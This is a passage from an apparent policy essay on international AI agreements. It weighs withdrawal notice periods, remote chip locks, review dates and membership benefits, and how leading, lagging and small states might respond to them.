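Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, used 619 environmental treaties to test whether withdrawal notice periods affect states' decisions to sign. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a state would sign were about ten times higher if a treaty required more than 12 months' notice than if it required exactly 12. But only about 2% of the treaties, roughly a dozen, required more than 12 months, and such treaties attracted fewer signatures between 1994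 and 2004.

Two of their other results suggest that a chip lock could make states less willing to join. States preferred notice periods they had accepted before, and no state has accepted a remote shutdown clause. The odds of signing were about 85% lower for treaties that let members respond to non-compliance by imposing sanctions or revoking the treaty.

All this evidence has a selection problem, because states choose which agreements to sign. A treaty with harsh exit terms may keep its members only because states that might want to leave never joined. Peacock and colleagues partly address this by checking states that joined after a treaty took effect and so probably had less say in its design. But a study of signed treaties cannot include negotiations that failed because the exit terms were too harsh. Signing an environmental treaty is also a small commitment compared with giving a rival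 power over one's data centres.

### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke bases the proposed notice period on how fast an outsider could catch up. He considers a state outside the agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members would need to respond in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This is at the 28th percentile of Koremenos and Nau's sample, so roughly a quarter of those agreements require less.

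The length of the notice period depends on what the outsider has to build. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months. If a training run at the limit needed a site that large, the same reasoning would allow a year's notice. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower training limit, which 1,000 H100 chips could reach in about a month. An outsider might already have a building suitable for that many chips, in which case no practical notice period would be short enough.

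Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If they could track the outsider's chips, they could see the danger and give notice sooner, so a longer notice period would do less harm.

The draft treaty's 12-month notice period has to be long because it protects the other members from the state that leaves. Finke's has to be short enough to protect a state that leaves because an outsider is catching up. An agreement could include both, with four months' notice if inspectors confirmed the outsider's progress and 12 months otherwise.

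A longer notice period can also outlast the government that gave notice. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's rules prevented it from leaving until November 2020. The United States rejoined under his successor within four months of leaving. It later gave notice again, so the delay did not settle whether it would stay in the agreement.

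Remote shutdown, which Finke's plan assumes is unavailable, would undo much of the benefit of a short notice period for withdrawal. If B's chips need licences from A, B may be legally free of the agreement after four months but still unable to respond to the outsider. Finke's clause would then protect B only if A kept signing licences or the chips unlocked when B left.

### Ways to reduce the fear of entrapment

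A review date is one remedy, because it limits how long a state can be stuck in the agreement. Finke proposes that a new organisation spend five years working out when members could safely relax the limits. If members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A review date weakens deterrence little at first but a lot once it is close, because B can prepare to race and wait for the agreement to end. Finke warns that AI developers would do this if they were confident that the members would not renew the agreement. The date reassures B only if B's chips no longer need A's signature afterwards. The blocs could sign licences in advance that take effect on the end date, but if they then extended the agreement, they would need a way to cancel those licences.

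Arms control treaties usually let a state that withdraws over extraordinary events judge for itself whether those events justify leaving. A law journal note, *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, argues that the state must still judge in good faith, but this requirement is hard to enforce. Suppose state A can remotely lock state B's chips. If A had to unlock them whenever B declared an emergency, the lock would deter almost no withdrawals, but if A could reject the declaration, B still could not leave without risking the use of its chips.

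A clause with a measurable trigger, such as an outsider operating a data centre above a stated size, would weaken deterrence less. Satellites can often detect such data centres, but B could still abuse the clause by secretly helping the outsider to build one. An outsider's progress would threaten every member, so the members might do better to raise the limit together than to let only B leave.

The parties could also put locks only in new chips, so that a state's exposure grew gradually. B could then see how A used its power before A could shut down most of B's computing. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest introducing their agreement in stages.

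Phasing in the locks weakens deterrence most at the start. In the extended model with winning worth 2, even a perfect lock cannot deter B while more than about 64% of its computing power is uncontrolled. If B replaced its stock at a steady rate over the 2.7 to 3.9 years that Petrie and Aarne expect, a perfect lock could not deter it until 12 to 17 months had passed, and a less reliable one would take longer. B might leave just before then. But phasing in the locks would be better for A than an agreement that B refused to sign.

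Another approach is to give members benefits they would lose by leaving. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Unlike the other remedies, this approach strengthens deterrence. In the same model, a benefit worth 0.3 that B would lose by leaving would raise the value of staying from 1 to 1.3, which is enough to keep B in the agreement without a lock.

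The benefit has to end when a state leaves the agreement. Many investment treaties have sunset clauses, which keep protections in force for years after a party ends the treaty. These clauses were meant to bind host countries, the ones that receive investment. In *Strategized Exit*, a study of 473 such treaties, Wu (2024) argues that a long sunset period may instead benefit a host country whose reputation has improved. B would similarly find it easier to leave if it could keep using A's data centres for years afterwards. But if A can end that access at will, B has the same reason to fear abuse as it does with a lock.

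### Whether fear of AI would make states accept a lock

Supporters of strong controls can reply that states convinced of extreme danger will care less about being unable to leave. Finke expects such states to give less weight to sovereignty, and points out that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept unprecedented international inspections. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires these inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, and inspectors cannot switch off a reactor. The inspections are therefore better evidence that frightened states will accept monitoring than that major powers will let a rival disable their infrastructure.

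However, the states willing to accept a lock may be the ones that need it least. In the earlier example, B stays even without a lock if it thinks a catastrophe is much worse than losing the race. If it thinks the two are equally bad, it has more reason to leave, but also more reason to refuse the lock before joining. Locks could therefore end up mainly on the chips of states that would have complied anyway, and their compliance would be little evidence of whether the locks worked.

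But a government that fears a catastrophe might still want a lock, because it also has to worry about other countries. It could accept a lock on its own chips in exchange for one on A's. If B's next leaders were less afraid of a catastrophe, they might want to leave, and a reliable enough lock could keep them in the agreement. The present government might welcome that restraint on its successors, though the lock would also leave them vulnerable to whoever next governed A.

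### Three kinds of state

A **leading AI state** gives up the most by joining. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American technological lead. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A leading state worried about AI therefore has a strong reason to want its rivals bound too. The offer of extra computing power would not attract it much, because it already has the most. It would probably prefer locks only in new chips and a right to leave if an outsider caught up. Both terms would weaken deterrence against the state best placed to win a race. If its leaders are frightened enough of AI, they may accept a full lock, mainly to restrain others.

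A **lagging major power** may expect to catch up. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (Meyer 2010) argues that a state expecting to grow stronger loses opportunities by accepting a high exit cost. Before joining, it will often demand either easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. A should usually prefer to offer more benefits, because easier exit would weaken the deterrent against withdrawal by a state that might soon be able to race without A's chips. If the lagging power instead expects to fall further behind, it may want strict exit terms for everyone, because they would also bind the leader.

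The argument from fear is harder to apply to this state, which may suspect that the leader is exaggerating the danger to protect its own position. If the state fears a catastrophe less than the leader does, it has more reason to keep racing. A lock on its chips would then be especially useful, but also especially hard to negotiate.

A small state that imports its chips has little chance of winning an AI race, so the threat of remote shutdown gives it little extra reason to stay in the agreement. But it fears losing hospital or banking services in a dispute between larger states. Exempting the chips that run those services from shutdown would reduce that fear and barely weaken deterrence, provided that nobody could use the exempt chips for frontier AI work. Benefits that end on exit would probably be enough to keep such a state in the agreement.

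A small importer that thought AI extremely dangerous could accept strong controls without giving up many ambitions of its own. Such a state would hardly need a lock to stop it from racing, but a lock would still be useful if a foreign developer tried to move a forbidden project there. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could get nearly all other states to join, using sanctions if necessary. If a small importer joined for the benefits or to avoid sanctions, that would be little evidence that a major power would accept the same lock.
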